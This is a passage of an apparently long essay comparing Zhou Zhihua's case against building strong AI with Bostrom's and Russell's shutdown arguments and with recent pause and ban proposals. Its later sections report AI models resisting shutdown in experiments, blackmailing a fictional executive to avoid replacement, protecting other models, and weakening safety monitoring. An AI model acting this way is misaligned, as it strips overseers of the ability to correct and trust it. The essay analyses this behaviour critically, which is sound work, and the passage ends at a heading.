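# Zhou Zhihua's view that strong AI should not be built, compared with Western arguments about AI risk

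## Zhou Zhihua's case against building strong AI

Zhou Zhihua, born in 1973, is a Chinese computer scientist who works on machine learning, the branch of artificial intelligence (AI) in which programs improve by finding patterns in data. He earned all his degrees at Nanjing University, where he teaches and founded the machine-learning group LAMDA. In 2023 the International Joint Conferences on Artificial Intelligence, one of the field's leading academic associations, elected him president of its board of trustees. He was the first person teaching at a mainland Chinese institution to hold the post, according to the South China Morning Post's *Scientist from Nanjing University takes up top role at international AI organisation* (2023).

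Zhou holds that AI research should make tools that help people, and he sees no need for machines with minds of their own. He has written little on the subject, and how much he rules out depends on what "strong AI" means.

### What the terms mean

The philosopher John Searle introduced the terms "strong AI" and "weak AI" in 1980. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) describes Searle's strong AI as aiming at machines that really think, and his weak AI as aiming at machines that only appear to. Searle imagined himself alone in a room, following a program for answering Chinese characters. His answers convince people outside that he speaks Chinese, but he doesn't understand any of it. By this definition, a machine could match human performance at every task and still count as weak AI.

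AI researchers have come to define these terms more by ability. Zhou uses "strong AI" to mean AI at least as capable as people, though descriptions of it sometimes add self-consciousness. Weak AI reproduces particular human abilities and serves as a tool. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) matches people across most cognitive tasks, whether or not it is conscious, and superintelligence far exceeds them in nearly all cognitive tasks. Zeng and Sun (2023), in *Whether We Can and Should Develop Strong AI*, a survey of Chinese opinion, use "strong AI" to cover both AGI and superintelligence.

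Consciousness is subjective experience, and self-consciousness is awareness of oneself as a distinct being. Autonomy is a system's capacity to choose and pursue courses of action without step-by-step human direction. It does not require consciousness: a self-driving car can have some autonomy without feeling anything. Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend. Relinquishment means deciding not to develop a technology at all, whereas a pause halts some development for a set time or until stated conditions are met.

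### What Zhou has said

Early in 2017, Zhou was already dividing AI into strong and weak forms and placing current research mainly in the weak category, according to *Who Will Win Practical Artificial Intelligence?* (2017), a review of AI engineering in China.

Zhou gave a fuller statement in a profile printed on 15 November 2017 by the People's Daily, the Chinese Communist Party's newspaper, and published in English by Nanjing University as *Artificial Intelligence*. He uses "artificial general intelligence" and "strong AI" interchangeably for the area of study that aims to build robots at least as smart as humans, and which often appears in science fiction films. Most scientists work on the other area, weak or narrow AI, in which machines imitate certain human abilities and help with daily work. In the profile, Zhou defines strong AI by ability alone, without mentioning consciousness, and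 does not call it dangerous.

In 2017, Zhou was concerned that the public expected too much of AI and feared the wrong things. He recalled Japan's "fifth-generation" computing programme of the 1980s, where high hopes turned into doubt and the research stalled. He said that AI research had never set out to threaten or replace human workers, and that machines would free people from repetitive mental work for work of a higher kind, just as car drivers took over from coachmen. He was talking about replacement at work, but by 2022 he was using similar language about the human species.

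In the profile, Zhou also draws what seems to be his favorite comparison, between birds and airplanes. People saw birds and wondered whether a machine could help them fly, and aerodynamics eventually gave them the airplane. It flies higher and farther than a bird, but it is less flexible and cannot give birth to "little airplanes". Zhou returned to the comparison in *Inspired, but not mimicking*, a panel discussion recorded by Zhao (2022) and published in National Science Review in April 2022. He said that aircraft fly by mechanisms very different from a bird's, and that there is no need to demand that they fly the same way.

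He supported this with the history of his own field. Almost all deep neural networks still use a simplified model of the neuron from 1943, so biology has helped. But researchers then spent half a century trying to copy the pulses real neurons use to signal, and this work did little to improve algorithms. Zhou thinks researchers can get ideas about what to attempt from neuroscience, but usually need mathematics and engineering to carry them out.

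As a point about method, this is persuasive. It is less reassuring about danger, because an airplane outdoes a bird at exactly the things people built it for, and a machine that reaches intelligence by a different route from ours could outdo people in the same way. Bin Liu (2021), in *"Weak AI" is Likely to Never Become "Strong AI"*, reports that people often use the same comparison to argue that weak AI is unlikely to grow into strong AI. The comparison doesn't support that conclusion, because aircraft show only that copying birds is unnecessary, not that a different design must be less capable than the original. Liu also points out that the field lacks a test for real understanding. That would make strong AI hard to recognise, but it gives no reason to think strong AI would be hard to produce.

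Zhou raised the danger in the 2022 discussion. The chair, the computer scientist Lin Huimin, asked whether AI needed consciousness and emotion. Zhou answered that computer scientists want intelligent tools that obey and help people. From that standpoint, there "seems no need" to try to create intelligent organisms with self-consciousness, which "may disobey or even take the place of human beings on this planet".

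Zhou's wording is milder than the position people might draw from it. Lin had asked about necessity, and Zhou replied in the same terms. "No need" is weaker than "should not", because something can be unnecessary and still permissible. Zhou's warning in the 2022 discussion also doesn't use the term "strong AI", which appears in the heading above the exchange and in the next speaker's reply. The 2017 profile includes a definition of strong AI but no warning about it.

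Zhou may have made a stronger claim in a short essay, 关于强人工智能 ("On Strong AI"), that researchers should not study strong AI even if it is possible. The China Computer Federation's magazine is thought to have published the essay in January 2018, but searches did not turn up the text, so the claim is unconfirmed. The 2017 and 2022 statements both predate the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and Zhou's view may have changed since.

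### Agreement and objection in 2022

Tan Tieniu, a pattern-recognition researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, agreed with Zhou and went further. He did not object to one system doing several tasks, but he thought a general AI that realised human intelligence as a whole was neither possible nor necessary. In his view, the field should not make it a major direction of research, because algorithms for specific purposes would be enough. He was objecting to a level of ability rather than, as Zhou had, to a kind of being. His practical advice has also become outdated sooner than Zhou's, since general-purpose language models now do much of what used to require separate programs.

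The psychologist Fu Xiaolan disagreed. Fu said that machines would seem to need self-consciousness if people want them to join human society and cooperate with them as counterparts. Fu also said that people and machines could not live together unless the machines recognised human emotion and responded to it properly.

Zhou replied by pointing to affective computing, research on algorithms that make people feel they are dealing with an agent that has emotions. He said such programs are only "exhibiting emotions", and that it is hard to say they have any. This answers much of Fu's objection, because recognising a feeling and responding suitably, as Fu asked, is a matter of behaviour, and a machine might do it without any inner experience. Zhou could also have argued that tools need not be anyone's counterpart.

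But if the right behaviour is enough for people and machines to live together, then the wrong behaviour, such as disobedience, should be enough to make a machine dangerous. The philosopher Nick Bostrom and the computer scientist Stuart Russell base their warnings on the claim that a machine can be dangerous without being conscious, and Zhou's treatment of emotion makes that claim hard for him to reject.

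Later in the discussion, Fu mentioned that some users fear stronger machines will harm people. Zhou said that most AI researchers want only helpful tools, that the public does not clearly see this, and that researchers should explain themselves better. He said that man-made organisms would come with "big risks", but that most researchers are not trying to make them. His reassurance therefore depends on whether he has described researchers' aims accurately.

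### The argument, step by step

Zhou never set out a formal argument. One that reaches "should not" from his remarks needs several steps that he did not supply:

1. AI research aims to make intelligent tools that obey and help people. (Stated in 2022, and in similar terms in 2017.)
2. Self-conscious machines may disobey people or take their place. (Stated in 2022.)
3. Tools can give people the help they want without being self-conscious. (Supplied, though the aircraft comparison and the remarks on emotion point to it.)
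4. So there is no need to try to create self-conscious machines. (Stated in 2022.)
5. Nobody should run so large a risk without a need. (Supplied.)
6. Work on tools will not produce self-conscious machines by accident. (Supplied.)
7. So researchers should keep to tools, and should not try to create self-conscious machines. (Supplied.)

The first premise is about researchers' motives, and Zhou hedges it by speaking of "most" researchers and, at one point, of "at least my own" motivation. *AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* (2024) notes that several groups in universities and industry openly aim at conscious AI. People also disagree about whether the field as a whole is heading towards AGI. Moreover, what a field aims to do doesn't establish what it should aim to do. Premise 1 is therefore no argument against a laboratory that wants to build a self-conscious machine, and the case has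 to rest on the risk.

Zhou says very little about the risk and doesn't explain why a self-aware machine would disobey. One possible reason is that it would come to care about its own survival. In 2020, the network-security researcher Fang Binxing wrote that AI systems that felt a need to defend their "right to survive" might harm people to protect themselves (collected in Wasil and Durgin, 2024, *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*). Fu made a related point in the 2022 discussion, saying that humans and animals need intelligence to stay alive, whereas computers have no desire to survive and just follow instructions. On both accounts, the danger comes from what the machine wants. Self-awareness might bring such desires, but Zhou doesn't show that it must, or that they could not arise without it.

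Many people seem to reject premise 5, though it sounds like common prudence. Zeng and Sun collected 1,032 valid responses in China between May and July 2021. About 77 per cent said that strong AI should be developed, and about 68 per cent said that it poses an existential risk to humanity. If everyone answered both questions, at least 45 per cent of the sample must have held both opinions. Among respondents with academic honours, the figures were 79 and 72 per cent. Respondents most often named productivity and relief from mental labour as benefits, which are large goods but not exactly needs. Zeng and Sun spread the questionnaire partly through their own WeChat contacts and drew heavily on people in AI and the natural sciences, so the figures are weak evidence about China at large. They do suggest that only a minority of people close to Zhou's profession opposed developing strong AI, and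 that a defender of premise 5 has to argue, as a few respondents did, that the benefits are too small or available by other means.

Zhou's "no need to try" covers deliberate attempts, but strong AI might also be built by accident. Some people think that consciousness might emerge from sufficiently complex machines. If they are right, a researcher could follow Zhou's advice and still produce what he fears. *On the independence between phenomenal consciousness and computational intelligence* (2022) counters that existing AI systems taken together already exceed human computational intelligence without being conscious, so computational intelligence does not bring consciousness. But *AI and Consciousness* (2026) argues that science cannot currently settle whether AI systems have subjective experience, since it has not settled hard cases even among humans, such as patients with disorders of consciousness.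 If so, premise 6 may be true, but nobody can check it, and a laboratory could not be sure that it had built only tools.

### What a refusal would cover

The argument so far concerns self-conscious machines. Under Zhou's 2017 definition of strong AI, the conclusion would be that nobody should build AI as capable as people. To support this much broader prohibition, the argument would need to show that any machine with human-level ability would be self-conscious, or would be just as likely to disobey without being so, and Zhou asserts neither.

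The two versions lead to different conclusions about a machine that is as clever as any human being, does what people tell it, and has no inner life. It is strong AI under the 2017 definition, but under the 2022 standard it is an intelligent tool that obeys and helps people, which is what Zhou says computer scientists are trying to make. His confirmed statements give no reason not to build it.

Another member of the 2022 panel, the biophysicist He Sheng, said researchers should first find out which mental functions require consciousness. If some human ability requires it, a machine could not match people in everything without being conscious, so a ban on conscious machines would also stop AI short of full human ability. If no ability requires it, the ban would leave engineers free to build machines of any capability.

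*AI Consciousness and Public Perceptions* recommends a worldwide moratorium until 2050 on research explicitly aimed at conscious AI, and argues that its limited scope makes it more feasible than a global ban on AI research. But even this scope is unclear, because the moratorium might also cover work on self-models, a machine's internal representations of itself. The neuroscientist Gu Yong told the 2022 panel about a robotic arm that moved at random until it had built a model of its own state, and could then pick up balls and carry them to a cup without feedback. Gu called this a useful kind of self-awareness. Zhou is unlikely to have had such an arm in mind when he spoke of organisms taking over the planet.

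People can also support a narrow ban for reasons quite different from Zhou's. Zhou's stated worry is about what the machines might do to people, whereas the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a global moratorium because he worries that people might create artificial beings that suffer. *Principles for Responsible AI Consciousness Research* (2025) discusses his call.

The narrow version does not cover autonomy. Zhou asks that tools obey, and a system that chooses its own steps towards a goal someone has given it can still be obeying. Gu's example was a self-driving car that has to work out what other vehicles are about to do. Zhou did not object to such machines, and he does not say in his published remarks how much independence a tool may have before it stops being a tool.

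### The same danger, a different remedy

Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai and colleagues, including Huang Tiejun and Gao Wen, had reached a different conclusion the year before the panel met. *Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2021) traces the dangers of AGI to three sources. One is that a system's "autonomous consciousness" may prove uncontrollable, which is close to Zhou's fear. The others are models that nobody can interpret and algorithms or hardware that fail, which would be dangerous even in a machine with no consciousness. The paper's Chinese title uses 强人工智能, literally "strong AI", where the English title uses "artificial general intelligence", so translation can hide the difference between the two senses.

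The paper recommends that developers prepare during research by verifying the theory, making models interpretable, setting strict limits on the system's basic values and agreeing on technical standards. When the system is in use, they should guard against human misuse, select its motivations and give it human values. The paper also urges international cooperation and the training of specialists, so that people are ready for the "coming era of AGI".

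That phrase shows the disagreement with Zhou more clearly than any of the recommendations. Liu and colleagues treat strong AI as on its way and want to prepare for it, while Zhou treats it as something researchers can decline to attempt. If strong AI is coming regardless, restraint in one field achieves little, and the pressing question is whether anyone could enforce restraint on everybody. But if building it is a choice, the safeguards look like an elaborate way to manage an unnecessary risk. The safeguards also assume that developers can fix the values of a system whose consciousness, according to the same paper, may be beyond control. Zhou's approach avoids this alignment problem as long as AI systems remain tools.

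In a 2024 security document quoted by Wasil and Durgin, China's national standards committee for information security tells providers of generative AI to treat with caution any model that can deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. These criteria do not depend on consciousness. Evaluators can test for each of these abilities, but nobody yet has a test for the self-consciousness that Zhou warned against.

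## Bostrom and Russell on the danger of superintelligence

Like Zhou, Nick Bostrom and Stuart Russell fear capable machines that do not obey people. But they trace disobedience to a machine having a goal and the competence to pursue it, so their argument does not require a test for self-consciousness.

### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, set out the argument that he developed two years later in his book *Superintelligence*. It depends on the difference between final goals, which an agent pursues for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it pursues because they help with something else. In outline:

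1. Almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal.
2. Whatever its final goal, a machine is usually more likely to achieve it if it stays in operation, keeps the goal unchanged and gains resources.
3. A sufficiently intelligent machine will work this out and act on it.
4. People can switch the machine off or change its goal, and they occupy resources it could use.
5. So a superintelligence whose final goal leaves out human welfare will often have reason to resist people, or to get rid of them.

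Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence can serve any goal. By "intelligence" he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. His examples are machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a particular island, calculate the decimals of pi or make paperclips. He thinks such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values.

One might object that a really intelligent being would see that counting sand is pointless. Bostrom has several replies. If David Hume was right that beliefs alone never move anyone to act, no insight would change the machine's goals. If Hume was wrong, a strong enough standing desire could still override whatever the machine came to believe. And even if moral facts move everyone who fully grasps them, a machine might plan superbly but lack the faculty for grasping them. *Bostrom on superintelligence 1* (2014),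 a commentary on the book, points out that much here depends on the words "could be", because designers could give a superintelligence final goals that are stable and overwhelming. The thesis implies that a clever machine need not be wise, but it concerns what is possible and doesn't predict which goals real machines will have.

The argument depends more on the claim about instrumental goals. A machine has a reason to survive even if it doesn't value survival itself, because it can usually do more for its goal if it is still running. It has a similar reason to stop people from changing the goal, because it would then no longer work towards the present one. Resources help with nearly any goal. Even a machine that only had to make 32 paperclips could keep using resources to recheck that it had made 32.

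Bostrom also warns that a machine might cooperate with people only as long as cooperation serves its goal, and stop once it expects to do better without them. Its past good behaviour would then be poor evidence of what it will do next.

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, thinks the argument needs much stronger premises than it is usually given. A machine may have many final goals, and respect for what people want may be among them. Staying in operation might serve one goal and damage another, so it doesn't follow that the machine will resist shutdown all things considered. This is especially so if staying in operation would cause a catastrophe, which would damage most of the goals a machine might have. The frightening conclusion requires assuming that the machine gives human welfare too little weight or none.

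That seems right, and Bostrom partly allows for it when he says that people might, with deliberate effort, build a superintelligence that values human welfare. The remaining dispute is about how likely developers are to get the goals right.

### Russell's uncertain machine

Russell, who co-wrote a standard AI textbook, thinks the usual way of building AI makes failure likely. Designers give a machine a fixed objective to optimise, but people cannot write down everything they care about, so the objective will be wrong somewhere. A machine that treats its objective as final has a reason to stop anyone from changing it. Even a machine told to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off because, as Russell puts it, "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". In *Human Compatible* (2019) he proposes that machines should aim at what people want, start out uncertain what that is, and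 learn about it from people's behaviour.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, formulates the idea mathematically. A robot can act at once and bypass human control, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait while a human decides whether to allow it or press the off switch. The robot aims to do what is best for the human but is unsure how good the action would be.

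Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, a well-informed human will allow the action when it is good and stop it when it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. The robot therefore does better by 6 on average if it leaves the switch alone, entirely because the human prevents a loss of 20 in 30 per cent of cases.

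This gain shrinks as the robot becomes more confident, because the human has fewer of its mistakes to catch. Human error also reduces the gain. If the human makes the wrong choice one time in ten, whether the action is good or bad, waiting is worth 5.7 and the gain is 4.7. If the human chooses at random, waiting is worth only 0.5, and the robot does better to act at once.

| Probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a well-informed human | Advantage of waiting | Human error rate at which the advantage is gone |
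|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 6 | about 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 2 | about 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 0.2 | about 2% |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

The bottom row describes a machine with a fixed objective. It is certain that the action is good, so it has nothing to learn from the human and gains nothing by waiting. If it expects the human to make even occasional mistakes, it has a reason to disable the switch. But the machine can be wrong despite its certainty, for instance because the human knows something it doesn't, and that is when people most need the switch to work.

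Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the human always chooses correctly, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They then model human error by assuming that people go wrong mostly when little is at stake. As with a flat error rate, the robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain, and less when the human is less reliable. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a setting where the human communicates preferences to the machine. If the human is imperfectly rational, the machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

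However, a robot with no idea what people want cannot choose useful actions to propose. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the need for a fine balance between a machine that resists correction and one too inefficient to be of use. The model also assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information. If there were another source, the robot might disable the switch, learn what it needed there and then decide for itself.

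The game's biggest assumption is that the robot already aims at what is good for the human. The game shows why such a robot would accept correction, but not how to train one.

Russell's machine does not simply obey people either. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool to give the child a big red off switch. The car should defer to people whose decisions carry information about what is best. Zhou asked for tools that obey and help people, but the car cannot both obey the toddler and help the toddler.

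### Does disobedience require self-consciousness?

Zhou said that organisms with self-consciousness "may disobey", but he did not say that only they may, so Bostrom and Russell do not contradict him. Their arguments do cast doubt on advice people might take from him, that researchers are safe as long as they stick to tools without self-consciousness. That advice is sound only if such tools can be relied on to obey.

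Bostrom argues that machines could seek survival without feeling a wish to live. He compares an instrumental goal to filing a tax return, which people do to avoid trouble, not because they have an urge to file. He also points out that software can copy itself and move between computers, so an advanced program might have little reason to protect any particular copy but would have reason to protect its goal. A machine could therefore resist correction without caring about itself as a distinct being, which is what self-consciousness would seem to add.

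A much simpler system illustrates the point. Thorstad discusses small programs that learn by trial and error to collect coins on a grid. In one example, the game ends after two moves, but the program can gain three more moves by stepping on a button that delays shutdown. Standard training often produces programs that go to the button first, because the extra moves let them collect more coins. Few people would think such a program is aware of itself. It isn't disobeying anyone either, since nobody has told it to leave the button alone. It has learned to delay shutdown from reward and practice alone.

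A defender of Zhou could reply that a machine must represent itself in some way before it can plan around its own shutdown. This may be true, at least of machines that reason explicitly about being shut down. But Gu's robotic arm also represented itself, and Zhou probably did not intend his warning for machines like that.

Self-consciousness doesn't guarantee disobedience either. People have it, and they follow instructions at work every day.

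### Experiments on shutdown

Recent experiments allow a partial test, because some existing AI systems interfere with their own shutdown. Thorstad reports that Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, a group that studies AI risks, gave thirteen leading models a list of mathematics problems. The models ran a command to fetch each problem. Partway through, they received a message that running the command again would trigger a script to shut them down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems.

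Three of the most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted shutdown between 88 and 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers added an instruction to comply with shutdown, the rate fell to 2 per cent for o3 and 0 for GPT-5, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted 67 per cent of the time when told that the instruction applied even if it interrupted the task, and 2 per cent of the time when told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

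Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which studies why models behave as they do, offered a less alarming explanation. In *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025) report testing Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar set-up. They used a stricter standard than Palisade, counting anything other than immediate compliance as a failure. Gemini complied in 7 per cent of 1,000 runs with the original instructions, and in 84 per cent when the instructions warned it to allow a shutdown. When the instructions made clear that shutdown came before the mathematics and explained how to comply, Gemini complied in every run, even when told that a newer model would replace it. The same instructions ended resistance in o3 and o4-mini, over 500 runs.

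In another version, the order to shut down came only after the model had finished its problems, and all three models always complied. If the models had a drive to survive, they should have resisted then too. Gemini's written reasoning also suggested that it often mistook the shutdown message for part of the puzzle.

This is good evidence against a strong survival instinct in those models. It is weaker evidence about Grok 4, which had resisted the most but which the DeepMind team did not test. Palisade's clarified instructions worked less well than DeepMind's in the team's tests, so compliance can depend on wording that an ordinary user might not think of.

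The reply weakens Bostrom's argument less than it may seem to. In the discussion below the post, one critic observed that a model that avoids shutdown to finish its task is behaving as the theory of instrumental goals predicts. A defender of the DeepMind result answered that the worrying case is a model with lasting goals of its own, and that a goal people can override with a sentence of instructions is far easier to manage. Both points seem fair. The experiment shows the behaviour Bostrom described, but clear instructions can still mostly suppress it.

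If models resisted because they had a task and confusing orders, their disobedience can be explained without self-awareness. This innocent explanation is therefore a bigger problem for the link between disobedience and self-consciousness than a wish to live, which might have suggested some self-awareness.

Confused instructions do not explain every case. A commenter on the same post pointed to experiments by the AI company Anthropic in which most models blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to replace them, even when they had no explicit goal and the replacement shared their aims. Anthropic's researchers could not say how much of this came from a desire for self-preservation, bad reasoning or suspicion of the set-up.

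AI models may also learn to disobey by imitating people. Fortune (2026) reported a University of California study in which models acted to protect other models from shutdown. One suggested explanation was that they had learned this from human writing, in which people protect those they care about. A model that learned disobedience this way would not need the chain of reasoning Bostrom describes or the self-consciousness Zhou discusses.

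Outside the laboratory, OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents doing routine work had weakened the company's own safety monitoring in two incidents, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Such cases show that a system can undermine human control while doing an ordinary job, even if no one asked it to. It is therefore unsafe to assume that a system will stay under human control because its makers intended it as a tool.

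These results don't show whether the systems are conscious. A system could behave this way with or without an inner life, and a model's remarks about its own survival may only imitate the text it learned from. Nobody can yet rule out that these systems have some consciousness, so their behaviour doesn't strictly prove that disobedience is possible without it. The coin-collecting program is better evidence on that narrow point, although it is a toy example. But a company can decide whether to trust an agent with its security without knowing whether the agent is conscious.

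### Whether to build it

Bostrom and Russell differ most from Zhou over what to do about the danger. They have looked for ways to make advanced AI safe, and they see great value in succeeding. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote that superintelligence would be the most important invention ever made, and that it was crucial to give it motives friendly to people.

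Bostrom is more impatient for superintelligence in his recent writing. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building it to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might cure the diseases and the ageing that kill most of them. In his simplest calculation, people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and about 1,400 with it if it does not kill everyone. Launching it immediately then raises life expectancy if (1 − x) × 1,400 > 40, where x is the chance that it kills everyone. This holds for any x below about 97 per cent.

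The figure depends heavily on the 1,400 years. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the same calculation would give a limit of about 33 per cent. Bostrom also deliberately counts only people alive now. If future generations count as well, extinction would destroy far more than the remaining lives of the present population, and even a small reduction in risk could justify a long wait. A reply that appears to be his, in the online discussion *Optimal timing for superintelligence*, says that he would not defend this standpoint as the correct one all things considered.

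Bostrom does not recommend launching at 97 per cent risk. When his models allow for safety research that lowers the danger over time, the best strategy is often to move quickly until AGI is possible and then pause for months or a few years before full deployment. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". If the initial risk is extreme and safety work achieves almost nothing, the best choice in the model is never to launch. But he worries that a badly designed pause could become permanent, and says that his analysis does not support any particular policy by itself. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström still reads the paper as mostly a case for rushing, which he calls abhorrent in present circumstances.

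Russell is more cautious than Bostrom. Bostrom lists him among the writers who have compared the race for AGI to Russian roulette, a comparison Bostrom rejects. In July 2025 Russell told an interviewer in Shanghai that he hoped to see less of an "arms race mentality" and more work on keeping AI under human control (Jin, 2025, *AI Expert Stuart Russell Urges AI ‘Arms Race’ End, Safety First*). He said that the only AI with value is AI that people can trust to act for their long-term benefit. Russell has also signed calls for a pause, but his own research has been about how to build machines that accept correction.

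Bostrom's surgery comparison challenges Zhou's remark that there seems to be "no need" for self-conscious machines only if curing disease and ageing requires such machines. Bostrom does not claim that it does, and a superintelligence without self-consciousness would serve his purpose just as well. Zhou could also argue that specialised tools might find the cures without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts part of this, saying that effective anti-ageing treatments from another source would make waiting less harmful and could make a much longer delay the better choice.

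## Calls to pause or ban advanced AI

Bostrom treats delay as a question of timing. The more radical idea that people should leave some technologies undeveloped reached a wide audience in April 2000, when Wired magazine published an essay by Bill Joy, co-founder and chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems.

### Joy, Kurzweil and the breadth of a ban

In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) worried about genetic engineering, robotics and nanotechnology (building machines on the scale of molecules). Unlike a bomb, which explodes once, a robot or engineered germ that copies itself can spread beyond anyone's control. Nuclear weapons also require rare materials and large facilities, but Joy thought the new dangers would require only knowledge. He expected human-level computing power by about 2030, and was troubled that he might be making tools for building "the technology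 that may replace our species".

Joy's fear is close to Zhou's fear of machines replacing people, except that Joy did not tie it to consciousness. His unease began in a hotel bar in 1998, where the inventor Ray Kurzweil was saying that people would become robots or fuse with them. John Searle, who had coined the term "strong AI", objected that robots couldn't be conscious, but this did not reassure Joy.

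Joy arrived at relinquishment by ruling out the alternatives. He thought that moving into space would leave most people behind, and that defensive shields against the new technologies would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. He concluded that the only realistic course was to limit the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. Such an argument is weaker if it overlooks a plausible alternative, and Joy gave little attention to designing machines that accept correction, which Russell later worked on.

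In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that the dangers were real but opposed giving up whole fields of technology. He argued that this would be economic suicide for a company or country and would drive the work underground, where only the least responsible people would continue it. He also argued that nobody could cancel nanotechnology as if it were a single project, because it grows out of miniaturisation in many industries. He supported what he called "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a guideline against making devices that can replicate in the natural environment, or a design in which devices must fetch the codes they need to copy themselves from a secure central server.

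By Kurzweil's standard, refusing to build any AI as capable as people would be far too broad. Refusing to build self-conscious machines is narrower, but nobody can yet tell whether a machine is self-conscious. In Kurzweil's examples, which all come from nanotechnology, an inspector can see whether a device copies itself. He did not say which kinds of machine intelligence people should give up.

### What the recent calls ask for

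In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the letter. The signatories, who included Russell, Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, wanted laboratories to use the pause to agree on safety rules. The leading laboratories did not pause.

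The same institute organised the Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025, which replaced the fixed period with two conditions. Under the statement, nobody should develop superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A month earlier, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They want a treaty that halts work towards superintelligence everywhere and puts all large collections of AI chips under international monitoring. They would set the limit for unmonitored collections as low as eight of the most advanced chips of 2024. If nothing else stopped a rogue data centre, they would have governments destroy it.

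*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386 employees of leading AI companies, asks for less than a pause or ban. It requests that the US government support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but it does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, said that "they don't want a pause" (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

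One signatory, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, has since proposed a law that would slow AI, though he calls stopping or pausing it "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and give independent evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The government could block training or releases that it judged too dangerous. A company would also have to wait before using a much stronger new model to help build the next one.

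In September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a much stricter bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules in force. The bill has not become law.

| Call | What must stop | Who must refrain | Until when | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute, March 2023 | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4 | All AI laboratories | At least six months | Voluntary and verifiable; a government moratorium if laboratories do not act |
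| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Developing superintelligence | Everyone | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Not stated |
| Yudkowsky and Soares, September 2025 | Work towards superintelligence, including research on more powerful methods | All countries | No date | Treaty, monitoring of chips, force as a last resort |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | Nothing yet | Nobody yet | Not stated | Tools still to be developed |
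| Amodei, November 2026 | Using a much stronger model to improve its successors; anything the government blocks as too risky | Leading AI companies | 60 to 90 days per model at first | Law, outside tests, evaluators inside companies |
| Sanders and Casar, September 2026 | Superintelligence; other advanced AI development for a time | Any person or organisation; agreements sought abroad | Ban permanent; pause until the regulator is working | Federal agency, up to 20 years in prison, a "corporate death penalty" |
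| Zhou, 2022 | No ban stated; "no need" to try to create self-conscious organisms | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

None of the first six calls uses consciousness to define the AI it would stop. The 2023 letter asked whether people should develop nonhuman minds that might eventually replace them, which sounds much like Zhou, but its request concerned how powerful a model is.

The bill comes closest to banning strong AI in Zhou's 2017 sense. Sanders and Casar define superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains, or that could easily be modified to do so. Most researchers would call that AGI. The wording is so loose that it may cover models already on sale, and the magazine Reason argued in November 2026 that the bill would criminalise today's AI. A separate clause covers systems able to plan and carry out the disempowerment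 of humanity. The new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous abilities, such as subverting shutdown commands.

Whether Zhou signed the 2023 letter or the 2025 statement is unconfirmed. *Pacing the Frontier* is a statement by company employees, and Zhou works at a university. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a three-page selection of Chinese statements, lists Zeng Yi, who ran the survey of opinion on strong AI, as a signatory of the 2023 letter. It does not mention Zhou, but a selection this short could easily leave him out.

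### Slowing down or stopping

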